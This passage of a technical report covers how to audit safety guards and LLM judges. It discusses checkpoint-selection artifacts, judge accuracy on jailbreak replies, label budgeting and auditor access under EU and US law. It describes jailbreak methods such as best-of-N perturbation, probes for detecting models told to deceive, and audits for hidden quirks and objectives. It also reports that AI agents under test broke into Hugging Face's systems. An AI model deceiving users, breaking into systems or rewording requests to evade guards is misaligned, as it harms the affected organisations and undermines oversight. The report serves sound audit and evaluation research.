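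Fixing the baselines in advance made a large difference to the result. The readout beat word counts alone in 18 domains, and without a prior commitment that could have been reported as the main result. The rule was also somewhat harsh on the readout, because picking the best of seven baselines on the test cases favours whichever was lucky there. This is the same selection effect, but here it biases the comparison against the readout.

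Small samples explain only some of the nine failures. Three of the domains had 36 or fewer cases per class, and in two others the best baseline scored at least 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. But the readout also failed on European data protection and on fundamental rights, where it had 100 cases per class and the best baselines scored 0.862 and 0.902.

### When the comparison itself is faulty

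Auditors may also want to know whether a guard's activations add information beyond its score. The usual test is to train one probe on the score alone and another on the score plus the activations, then check whether the second predicts the labels better. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that the second probe can do better even when the activations add no information beyond the score.

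The researchers tested whether *routing signals*, which show how an image classifier directs an image through its internal parts, help to predict the classifier's mistakes. To measure how often the test gives a false positive, they made data for which the correct answer was no. On half of the images, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of a correct classification from the model's confidence alone. On the other half, they kept the real confidence and routing signals but replaced the record of right and wrong classifications with random draws from that curve. Because these draws depended only on confidence, routing signals could not improve the predictions.

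With 100 sets of random labels for each of six models, a small neural network still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 comparisons, while a logistic probe showed none. The neural network's rate ranged from 8% to 100% across the six models, so the overall 51% is not a general error rate.

This happened because the software kept the *checkpoint*, or saved version, of each network with the best accuracy on validation data, but Liang and colleagues compared the finished probes mainly by log loss, which also depends on how confident a prediction is. Correct predictions with probabilities of 60% and 90% count equally towards accuracy, but their log losses are 0.51 and 0.11. The probe that received only confidence reached its best accuracy early, before its probabilities had become accurate. The probe with routing signals trained for longer, so the signals appeared to add information.

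To confirm this, they trained every network for 100 passes through the data and compared two checkpoints from the same training run:

| | Checkpoint with best accuracy | Checkpoint with lowest log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass kept, confidence only | 18 | 56 |
| Average pass kept, with routing | 37 | 42 |
| Excess log loss, confidence only | 0.0264 | 0.0007 |
| False gains in 120 comparisons | 50 | 0 |

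The excess is measured against the curve that generated the labels. A second implementation of the network gave 83 false gains with the first checkpoint and none with the second checkpoint. Replacing the routing signals with pure noise gave 80 with the first and none with the second, so the fault did not come from routing.

The repaired test rarely gives false alarms, but it misses small real effects. When Liang and colleagues added a weak real signal to the routing data, the repaired test found it in none of 40 trials. A *conditional permutation test* found it in 21 of the 40, and gave one false alarm in 40 trials without a signal. This test swaps routing signals between images, favouring swaps that are plausible given the model's outputs, and retrains the probe after each of 79 rounds of swapping. A gain counts only if it is larger than nearly all the gains after swapping. Including the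 original fit, the test requires 80 fits, which is practical for a small probe but not for a full guard model.

Nobody has repeated this experiment on guard models. The Internal Compliance Score has no checkpoints to choose, so this fault can't affect it, though it could affect a neural network trained on the same activations. An auditor can check a comparison for false gains by fitting a curve from the guard's scores to the labels, then drawing new labels from the curve and rerunning the whole comparison on them, repeating both steps a few hundred times. This uses only stored scores and activations. If the comparison reports a gain in more than a few per cent of the runs, the auditor should repair it before using the real labels.

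## Reasoning judges, human labels and how to divide the budget

Careful statistics can't make up for wrong reference labels, and more reliable labels usually cost more. The table gives the price of one verdict from several kinds of evaluator, using the earlier GPU price and an invented price of ten cents per human label.

| Evaluator | Price of one verdict |
|---|---|
| Guard or judge that outputs one word (8 billion parameters) | 0.003 cents |
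| Judge that reasons in writing (gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion) | 1.4 cents |
| Panel of three such reasoning judges | 4.3 cents |
| One human reviewer | 10 cents |
| Three human reviewers | 30 cents |

Having a judge write out its reasoning can be worth the cost. On the crossed rules and scenarios, a judge solved no templates without written reasoning and about three quarters of a small sample with it. Some judges check a response in several explicit steps, which *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts with the usual single call, but each step adds to the cost. Human labelers are slower still, and they disagree with each other, which is the reason to pay three of them.

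Repeated calls to the same judge average out random errors, but they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reverses 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1, a setting that leaves some randomness in the output.

### Safety judges against 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well automatic judges recognise successful attacks on chatbots. It used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The simplest method sends the request unaltered, while *best-of-N* makes random changes to its characters and tries up to 10,000 times. The other three search for added text or new wording that makes the model comply.

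The StrongREJECT judge screened the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged. They rated each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272. These add up to 6,642, although the paper also gives the total as 6,442. A check of 90 of the hired labellers' assignments found 95% agreement on whether the reply was harmful.

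Only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers then ran four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers blame three differences between these replies and the ones on which developers usually validate judges:

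- *Attacks* can distort the output, so that a harmful reply no longer looks like the harmful replies a judge learned from.
- *Models* write in different styles. With unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma.
- *Kinds of harm* differ in difficulty. Subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

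A new threshold wouldn't have helped much. On the replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

The comparison with a coin flip holds only for replies that another judge has already flagged. The test leaves out plain refusals, which most judges get right. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 replies are refusals that every judge passes, and the judges are right about 57% of the rest. Their accuracy over all 10,000 is then 95.7%, which may partly explain why other tests report such high agreement with people. The labels also count willingness to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work, so a judge that looks for usable instructions is marked wrong for following a different definition. All four judges date from 2024, and the results may not apply to newer models that reason in writing.

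The difficult replies still matter, because they determine how successful an attack appears. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, best-of-N will produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 attempts, and one is enough to count as a success. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

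They also suggest keeping only the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain comes from selecting the requests and measuring accuracy on the same data. A benchmark of easily judged requests also leaves out the subtle harms that an auditor may care about most.

### Why a panel may not help

If three judges each err on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs on only 10.4%. The safety judges' errors were far from independent. Three of the four judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong. On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

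Using three similar judges instead of one triples the price, but their agreement does not make a verdict trustworthy. Their disagreements are more useful because those are the cases a person should read.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

An expensive model can also check a guard's verdicts. *CorrectGuard*, by Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft (2026), tests this for services where privacy rules forbid people to read the texts. Its predictors receive a text and the guard's verdict, and estimate whether the verdict is correct. The study used thirteen datasets and always tested a predictor on one it had no examples from.

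They compared three kinds of predictor. They gave GPT-5.4 instructions and ten labelled examples in its prompt (*in-context learning*), and they fine-tuned Phi-4, an open model. The cheapest predictor was a small neural network that reads an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that summarises the text. The table gives each predictor's accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

| Guard | Always trust the guard | GPT-5.4, ten examples | Fine-tuned Phi-4 (14 billion) | Network on embeddings |
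|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 billion) | 0.58 | 0.825 | 0.734 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 0.68 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.706 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 0.69 | 0.827 | 0.762 | 0.703 |

Every text in these datasets is either safe or unsafe, so predicting that a "safe" verdict is wrong amounts to labelling the text "unsafe". GPT-5.4 was in effect a second guard, and was more accurate on average. But the gain was uneven. With Qwen3Guard, GPT-5.4 beat simply trusting the guard on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

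The better predictions cost more because each one takes a call to a commercial model with ten examples in the prompt. The small network needs only one call to an embedding model and almost no further computation, but it found just 29% of gpt-oss-safeguard's errors, while GPT-5.4 found 62%.

One practical advantage of the cheaper predictors is that they output probabilities. GPT-5.4's interface returned only a yes or no, so Faulkner and colleagues couldn't use it to rank verdicts from most to least reliable. With the best of the cheaper rankings, an operator could accept between 24% and 36% of a guard's verdicts while keeping the error rate among them at 10%. Finding the cut-off for accepting verdicts on new traffic would take labels, because the probabilities were off by 20 percentage points or more on average. Averaging them would also give a badly wrong estimate of a guard's accuracy, and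 Faulkner and colleagues advise against using them for that.

### Correcting a judge's count

An auditor who only wants an overall rate, such as the share of replies that break a rule, doesn't need every verdict to be right. If the judge's error rates are known, the auditor can correct the total. Let b be the true share of violations, p the share of violations that the judge flags, and q the share of compliant cases that it passes. The judge then flags a share

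**r = b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − q)**

Solving for b gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from epidemiology:

**b = (r + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)**

Suppose a judge flags 15% of replies, catches 80% of violations and passes 90% of compliant replies. The corrected share of replies that are violations is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 7%, so more than half of the flags are false.

The denominator, p + q − 1, is Youden's J. It equals twice the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of p and q) minus one, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues on this basis that balanced accuracy is the right measure for judges. A small J makes the correction useless because dividing by it magnifies any error in r. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 57%, like the average safety judge above, has a J of 0.14, so an error of one percentage point in r becomes an error of about seven points in b.

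The correction also assumes that p and q are the same in the audit as in the sample used to measure them. The safety judges' accuracy changed with the attack and the model that wrote the reply, so error rates from a published benchmark may not apply. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into its estimate and has a version that lets them vary between groups of cases. An auditor still needs some labels to estimate the rates.

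Correcting for a suspected bias without labels can make matters worse. Judges are often said to favour long answers, so an obvious fix is to adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that this adjustment made the choice of the best candidates less accurate on machine-written summaries where people also gave the longer ones higher scores. The adjustment helped only where length was unrelated to quality.

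### Adding cheap scores to a few labels

*Prediction-powered inference* measures a judge's bias on the audited data itself. The auditor draws a random sample of n items for people to label and runs a cheap judge on those items and on N others. In the form that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse, the estimate is

**average cheap score on the N unlabelled items + average of (label − cheap score) on the n labelled items**

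Its variance, the square of its standard error, is

**Var(cheap score) / N + Var(label − cheap score) / n**

With labels alone, the variance is Var(label) / n. If N is large, the cheap scores reduce this variance only when the differences between label and score vary less than the labels do.

Adding a judge's scores often doesn't reduce the number of human labels an audit needs. Suppose a guard errs on 100 of every 1,000 items, and an auditor wants to estimate that 10% error rate. A judge catches 50 of the errors and raises 100 false alarms, so it is wrong on 150 items, or 15%. The unweighted estimate takes the judge's average over all the items it scores and corrects it by the average difference between judge and human on the labelled items. The human labels have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The differences average 0.05 and have a variance of 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. The unweighted estimate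 would therefore need about 1.6 times as many labels to be as precise as labels alone, even if the judge scored unlimited items.

The remedy is to give the cheap scores less weight. The weighted estimate is

**average label + w × (average cheap score on unlabelled items − average cheap score on labelled items)**

and the best weight is

**w = Cov(label, cheap score) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(cheap score)]**

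where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Here it is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.035, and the variance of the cheap score is 0.1275. With 300 labelled and 30,000 unlabelled items, w is 0.27.

Suppose people find guard errors in 11% of the labelled items. The proxy flags errors in 17% of those items but only 15% of the unlabelled ones, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too many errors. The unweighted estimate subtracts the full 2-point difference from 11%, which gives 9%. The weighted estimate subtracts only 0.27 × 2 points, which gives about 10.5%.

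| Method, with 300 labels | Standard error, in percentage points | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.73 | 300 |
| Unweighted estimate | 2.23 | 181 |
| Best weight | 1.64 | 335 |

With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone, but in practice the auditor also has to estimate the weight from the sample. The 30,000 judge scores add as much precision as 35 more human labels, which would cost $3.50 at ten cents each. The scores would cost about 90 cents from a judge that outputs one word and $430 from one that reasons in writing.

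### Why a weak judge can't save more than half the labels

With unlimited cheap scores and the best weight, the share of labels an auditor saves equals the squared correlation between label and cheap score. The table applies this to several possible proxies for the same guard, with 100 errors per 1,000 items:

| Guard errors found | False alarms | Items on which the proxy is wrong | Labels saved, at most |
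|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 50 | 100 | 15% | 11% |
| 50 | 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% | 44% |
| 90 | 10 | 2% | 79% |

Three of these proxies are equally accurate, but they save 0%, 20% and 44% of the labels. A proxy that never reports an error is right 90% of the time but saves no labels. An auditor who knows only how often a judge agrees with people therefore can't tell how many labels the judge will save.

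Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system is right, the squared correlation is at most 0.5, so no unbiased method can save more than half the labels. The table shows why. A judge that makes as many mistakes as the guard can at best find every guard error and raise one false alarm for each, which makes half of its reports false. For this guard, that caps the saving at 44%.

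The limit depends on several conditions. The items to label must be a random sample, the labels must have two values, and the method can't use anything about an item except the judge's score. Most importantly, the judge must be no more accurate than the system. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the ceiling rises from doubling the effective number of labels to multiplying it by eight. In the CorrectGuard tests, GPT-5.4 made about 0.42 times as many mistakes as Granite Guardian, which would put the ceiling at nearly five. A judge can be more accurate than the system when judging is easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialist judge.

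In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores helped a little. The models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an auditor uses. The proof matters most for the best guards, because judges that make fewer mistakes than they do are hard to find.

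### How many items to label

The limit concerns the number of labels, but an auditor's budget is in dollars. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives what share of items to label when a cheap score costs c and a human label costs h. The derivation uses the unweighted estimate, where V is the variance of the labels and M is the average squared difference between label and cheap score.

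1. If people label a share s of the items, an average item costs c + s × h. A budget of B dollars therefore covers T = B / (c + s × h) items.
2. The variance of the estimate is (V − M + M/s) / T.
3. Substituting T gives (c + s × h) × (V − M + M/s) / B.
4. Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on s. One, s × h × (V − M), grows with s, and the other, c × M / s, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal.

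The best share is therefore

**s = √[c × M / (h × (V − M))]**

The proxy in the earlier example has an M of 0.15, larger than the V of 0.09, so the formula has no solution and the auditor should simply buy labels. Rescaling the score first makes it usable again. Among the 150 items that the proxy reports, 50 are real guard errors, so the auditor replaces "error" with 0.33. Among the other 850, 50 are errors, so "no error" becomes 0.06. After this step M equals V × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between label and score, and the formula becomes

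**s = √[(c / h) × (1 − ρ²) / ρ²]**

The judge is worth using only if ρ² is greater than c / (c + h). The table applies this to the prices above, plus an invented price of $5 for a legal expert's label. Each cell gives the share of items to label and the share of the budget saved compared with reaching the same precision using human labels alone.

| Judge and price of a label | ρ² = 0.11 | ρ² = 0.5 | ρ² = 0.8 |
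|---|---|---|---|
| One-word judge, 10 cents | label 5%, save 10% | label 2%, save 48% | label 1%, save 79% |
| Reasoning judge, 10 cents | label all, save nothing | label 38%, save 5% | label 19%, save 38% |
| Reasoning judge, $5 | label 16%, save 7% | label 5%, save 44% | label 3%, save 75% |

A reasoning judge that reaches the theoretical limit of 0.5 saves almost nothing when labels cost ten cents each, but nearly half the budget when they cost $5. A one-word judge adds little to the total cost in either case, so the auditor should choose it whenever its scores correlate with the labels about as well as the reasoning judge's do.

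Human labels can take up most of the budget even when people label only a small share of the items. With a one-word judge, a ρ² of 0.5 and $100, the best plan covers about 57,000 texts and has people label 980 of them. Those labels cost $98. The formula assumes that this many texts are available, which is plausible for an operator's traffic but not for a benchmark of 3,000 items.

The auditor also has to know ρ² before applying the formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of estimating such quantities. In one, they took the values from earlier comparisons between other models and used them to estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1. Their method needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required for the same precision. Each expensive rating came from ten calls to a larger model, not from people.

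When they had no earlier comparisons, they spent the first 200 labels on estimating the values, and the gain was smaller. For a guard that errs on 10% of items, 200 labeled items would include only about 20 of its errors, so the auditor would get a rough estimate of ρ² at best.

### Which items to label

Random sampling uses many labels on easy items. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule for labeling items more often when the judge is likely to be wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each difference between the human label and the judge's score by the item's chance of selection. If people label only a tenth of the items on which the judge is confident, each mistake they find there counts ten times.

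Selective labelling works well only when the judge's confidence predicts its mistakes. On a set of very easy and very hard comparisons, it clearly beat random labelling. On the full set, and on a question-answering task with human labels, it was only slightly better.

An auditor comparing guards can use their verdicts to choose which texts to label. If two guards return the same verdict on a text, they are both right or both wrong, so that text can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose two equally good guards disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 texts. With 300 labels from a random sample of all the texts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points. With 300 labels from a random sample of the disagreements, it is about 0.6 points, which would take about 3,000 labels if the auditor sampled from all the texts. To estimate how accurate either guard is, the auditor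 also needs labels for some of the texts on which they agree.

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, use a more elaborate procedure to choose which verdicts people should verify. It applies to judges that pick the better of two answers, and it also reverses verdicts that it considers wrong:

1. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, turns each pair of answers into a vector of numbers.
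2. A small network learns from the verified verdicts to predict whether the judge agrees with people.
3. The procedure passes evidence from verified comparisons to uncertain ones with similar vectors.
4. People verify some of the comparisons that remain uncertain, and the process repeats.

On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels. Four standard classifiers, each with 590 labels, all lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with people. For the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, though results varied by almost ten points between runs. Part of this gain may come from the reward model, since developers typically train reward models on human preferences.

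The method for selecting comparisons had little effect on agreement. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full method raised agreement by 3.33 percentage points, and a version that chose comparisons at random raised it by 2.80. Without step 3, agreement fell by about ten points with either selection method. An auditor who wants to save labels can therefore start with a random sample, which also gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's accuracy. AURA's verified cases would give a biased estimate because the procedure picks cases that are uncertain.

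### A cheap judge inside an expensive audit

Cheap scores can also fail to save money when judging is only a small part of the total cost. In June 2026, an independent experimenter tested this on AuditBench, where an AI agent questions a model to find a hidden quirk that its makers trained into it. The experimenter fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to score signs of misaligned behaviour and gave it to the agent, a version of Claude Sonnet, as an optional extra tool.

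The agent used the judge in every run, about seven times on average. But in 98% of these calls, the judge scored a reply the agent had just obtained while testing its own theory, so the judge rarely suggested a new direction. When the experimenter told the agent to consult the judge early, the number of calls rose to about sixteen, the agent needed 48 rounds of questioning instead of about 40, and the cost per audit rose by 17%.

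In a small trial, the share of quirks that the agent identified rose from 48% to 60%, but this gain disappeared in a larger test with 25 runs per quirk. Of the seven quirks in that test, the judge clearly helped with one and hurt with another, and its training data had included examples of both quirks. With seven comparisons, even these two effects could be due to chance.

Claude Sonnet accounted for 97 to 99% of the cost and the judge for at most 0.02%, so even a free judge would have saved almost nothing. The judge could have reduced the bill only by shortening the agent's investigation, but the investigation did not get shorter.

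## Who can run which audit

The budgets so far assume that an auditor can run any test worth its price. An outsider often can't, because the operator decides what outsiders may see. The cheapest readouts, for example, need activations. The operator of a hosted chatbot has those, but an outside auditor who uses the chatbot through its website or programming interface (API) usually receives only text.

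The gap between outsiders and operators is smaller for open-weight guards, whose activations anyone can read. Outsiders still lack the operator's threshold, policy text and model version, and the traffic that reaches the guard. An audit of a downloaded copy therefore measures the guard as the auditor configured it, which may not be how the operator runs it.

### What each access level allows

| Access | Tests it makes possible | Still out of reach |
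|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Error rates at the operator's threshold, crossed rules and scenarios, edits with a placebo | AUROC, results at other thresholds |
| Output probabilities | AUROC, the effect of any threshold, recalibration | Readouts of the audited model |
| Activations and weights | Readouts, gradient methods, refitting after an update | Live traffic, unless the operator shares it |

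The strictest test of whether a detector applies its rule crosses rules with scenarios, and it requires only the detector's verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger paid about a third of a cent per call to Claude Haiku 4.5, so running all 800 crossed cases at that price would cost less than $3. Limited access is therefore a poor reason to skip this test for any detector that accepts a written rule.

An auditor can sometimes get a rough score from verdicts. Qwen3Guard's three labels amount to two thresholds. If a commercial judge's verdicts vary between identical calls, the auditor can submit each text ten times and use the share of calls that flag the text as a score with eleven possible values, at ten times the price. Repeated calls don't help with a guard that always returns the same verdict for the same text.

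Output probabilities help most when a guard ranks inputs well but has a bad threshold. The hypothetical guard in the first section only needed a new threshold, but an auditor with only its verdicts would have recommended replacing it. A single risk score isn't enough for every test that uses probabilities, though. CoDeC, for example, needs the probability of each token in a benchmark item, and a hosted guard that returns only its confidence in "unsafe" doesn't supply those.

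An operator could also run a readout itself and send the auditor only the scores. For 3,000 texts and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the auditor would receive 3,000 numbers instead of roughly 100 million activations. The auditor would have to trust that the operator ran the agreed texts through the agreed model.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one resource can make up for another. They varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the *probe*, here a neural network that turns what the auditor sees into a finding. The lowest access level provides only the model's output. The next adds the model's raw score or a summary of its word probabilities, and later levels add hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. They trained a probe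 64 times for each combination and tested it on data it hadn't seen.

Their first task was to estimate a classifier's *fairness gap*:

**gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |**

One study trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding the gap in some and penalising it in others, which produced a wide range of gaps. The probe then estimated an unfamiliar classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, adding queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to average.

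In the second task, a dishonest developer reports the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and gave the probe one query at a time with the reported response. To make each false response plausible, they took it from the nearest input that received the opposite prediction with similar confidence. A probe that received only the prediction stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it learned from. Averaged over the other settings, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data hardly helped.

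The probe scored 0.50 partly because it judged each response alone and had never seen the classifier before. An auditor of an open-weight guard can do a simpler check by running the same texts through a downloaded copy and comparing the verdicts. With a closed guard, the auditor could send some of the test texts through an ordinary customer account and see whether the verdicts match those from the audit.

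The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model, told to deceive, gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It learned from 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts, with these average AUROCs:

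| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The first value follows from the published gain of about 0.17. Nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These probes detected the kind of lie they were trained on much better than other kinds. With all hidden layers and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind used in training and 0.67 on the others. On one of the others, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes scored only 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. When a probe could read hidden layers, adding training transcripts usually made transfer slightly worse. The readouts of compliance had the same weakness,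 and in both cases deeper access did not make up for a lack of labels from the right source.

### Why the exchange rate may not hold for guards

To find how much of one resource can replace another, Goyal and colleagues draw *level curves*, which connect combinations of resources that give equally good audits. If the same curve passes through a combination with much access and few queries and one with little access and many queries, the auditor can make up for less access with more queries. Where a curve runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

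In the table of lie-detection results, an auditor without access to hidden layers who collects thirty times as many transcripts still does slightly worse than one with access to a single layer. At the hypothetical price of ten cents a label, the 2,900 extra transcripts would cost $290. But for Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers, so how well extra transcripts replace layer access can vary between models even when the task stays the same.

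The curves also make the audits look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because each point shows the best of 64 runs on the test data. Picking the best run favours combinations whose results vary widely, much as choosing the best layer favoured random directions. Other probe designs might do better with the same resources, so the curves don't mark the limit of what an auditor could achieve.

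Nobody has drawn such curves for guard models or LLM judges. A guard's error rate is an average over its outputs, like the fairness gap, so by analogy more labelled texts would probably help more than access to activations. Checking that the operator submitted the guard it actually uses is closer to the manipulation task, where access mattered most. But the small classifiers took five numbers as input, whereas a guard takes whole conversations, and none of the three tasks involved checking whether a safety verdict was correct.

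The fairness probes learned from 1,155 classifiers, far more than the number of guards on the market, so researchers repeating the study on guards would have to fine-tune variants. By the earlier estimates for a small language model, that would cost about $50 with 400 texts per variant and about $5,800 with 50,000. The researchers would also need correct labels and full access to every variant, though the auditors they wanted to advise would have neither.

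### The dispute over deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need deeper access because outputs alone leave too much hidden. Goyal and colleagues also point to an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in which auditors searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team limited to the API did not. However, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals only slightly outperformed those without it.

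Outside investigators may get only narrow access even after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

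Companies object that deeper access would expose trade secrets, other confidential business information and personal data. They can point out that researchers have already used ordinary API access to work out characteristics of a hosted model, recover text from its training data, train cheaper models on its answers and find prompts that defeat its safeguards. Guards add a further risk, because someone who can see a guard's exact score can reword a harmful request until the score drops below the threshold.

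These objections apply more strongly to giving many outsiders unsupervised access than to admitting an auditor who works on the company's premises and takes away only agreed results. Some companies have begun to admit *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company and see more than outsiders do. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. Embedded evaluators give up some independence, and Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of such evaluators with a larger body of freer auditors who have less access.

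If most of the benefit comes from the hidden layer nearest the output, as the lie-detection results suggest, an auditor could ask for that layer alone. Companies might find this easier to grant, since they would keep the weights and the other layers to themselves. But this is not a general rule, because the layer nearest the input added useful evidence in the manipulation task.

### What the law requires of platforms

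Of the laws covered here, the European Union's Digital Services Act bears most directly on the accuracy of guards. Article 15 requires online intermediaries to publish regular reports on their content moderation. For automated moderation, the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", according to Prighter's copy of that part of the Act, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Most small firms are exempt. The duty has applied since 17 February 2024, according to the European Commission. The Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that reports are due at least once a year, or twice for the largest platforms and search engines, and that the first round in a common format was due in late February 2026.

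A guard or LLM judge that a social network uses to remove posts falls under this duty. The Act defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, so it is a poor fit for a guard that checks a company chatbot's own replies. The Act does not cover a judge that researchers use to score models.

Under Article 15, outsiders get a published figure but no access to the detector, and the provider pays to produce the figure. How much the figure reveals depends on what the provider measures. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object that the Act doesn't specify the data or the correct labels for measuring accuracy, and that accuracy in the literal sense is an unsuitable measure when violations are rare.

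In the earlier stream of 10,000 messages with 100 violations, a detector that catches 85 violations and raises 990 false alarms is right on 8,995 messages, or 90%, while one that flags nothing is right on 99%. Accuracy is therefore misleading here, and a useful report would give the share of violations caught and the share of flags that are right. The share of violations caught is expensive to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about ten violations. Finding a hundred would take about 10,000 labels, or $1,000 at ten cents each.

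Platforms can't get these figures from their logs, because someone has to judge whether the system's actions were right. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* tried to assess automated moderation from Meta's disclosures and concluded that counts of a system's actions cannot show its mistakes.

Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense. The audit covers the whole chapter that contains Article 15, so auditors can examine the published error rates as well as the report's format. Zornetta (2026) regards these audits as an answer to the longstanding problem that outsiders could not verify what platforms said about themselves.

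The auditors get broad access. Prighter's copy of Article 37 gives them access to "all relevant data and premises" and answers to their questions. Detailed rules from the European Commission (2023), which Eurlexa reproduces, add information about IT systems and data sources, and explanations of relevant algorithmic systems. An auditor could reasonably use these provisions to ask for a guard's scores on a random sample of posts. It is less clear whether "relevant data" includes activations. Article 37 gives other researchers no access, and the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

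### What the law requires of AI developers

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not content moderation, so the high-risk rules normally cover a guard only when it is part of a high-risk system. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them at their own cost. The Commission and the experts it appoints can also request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Act gives independent auditors no general right to test a guard.

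Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. The comparable laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) don't require independent audits.

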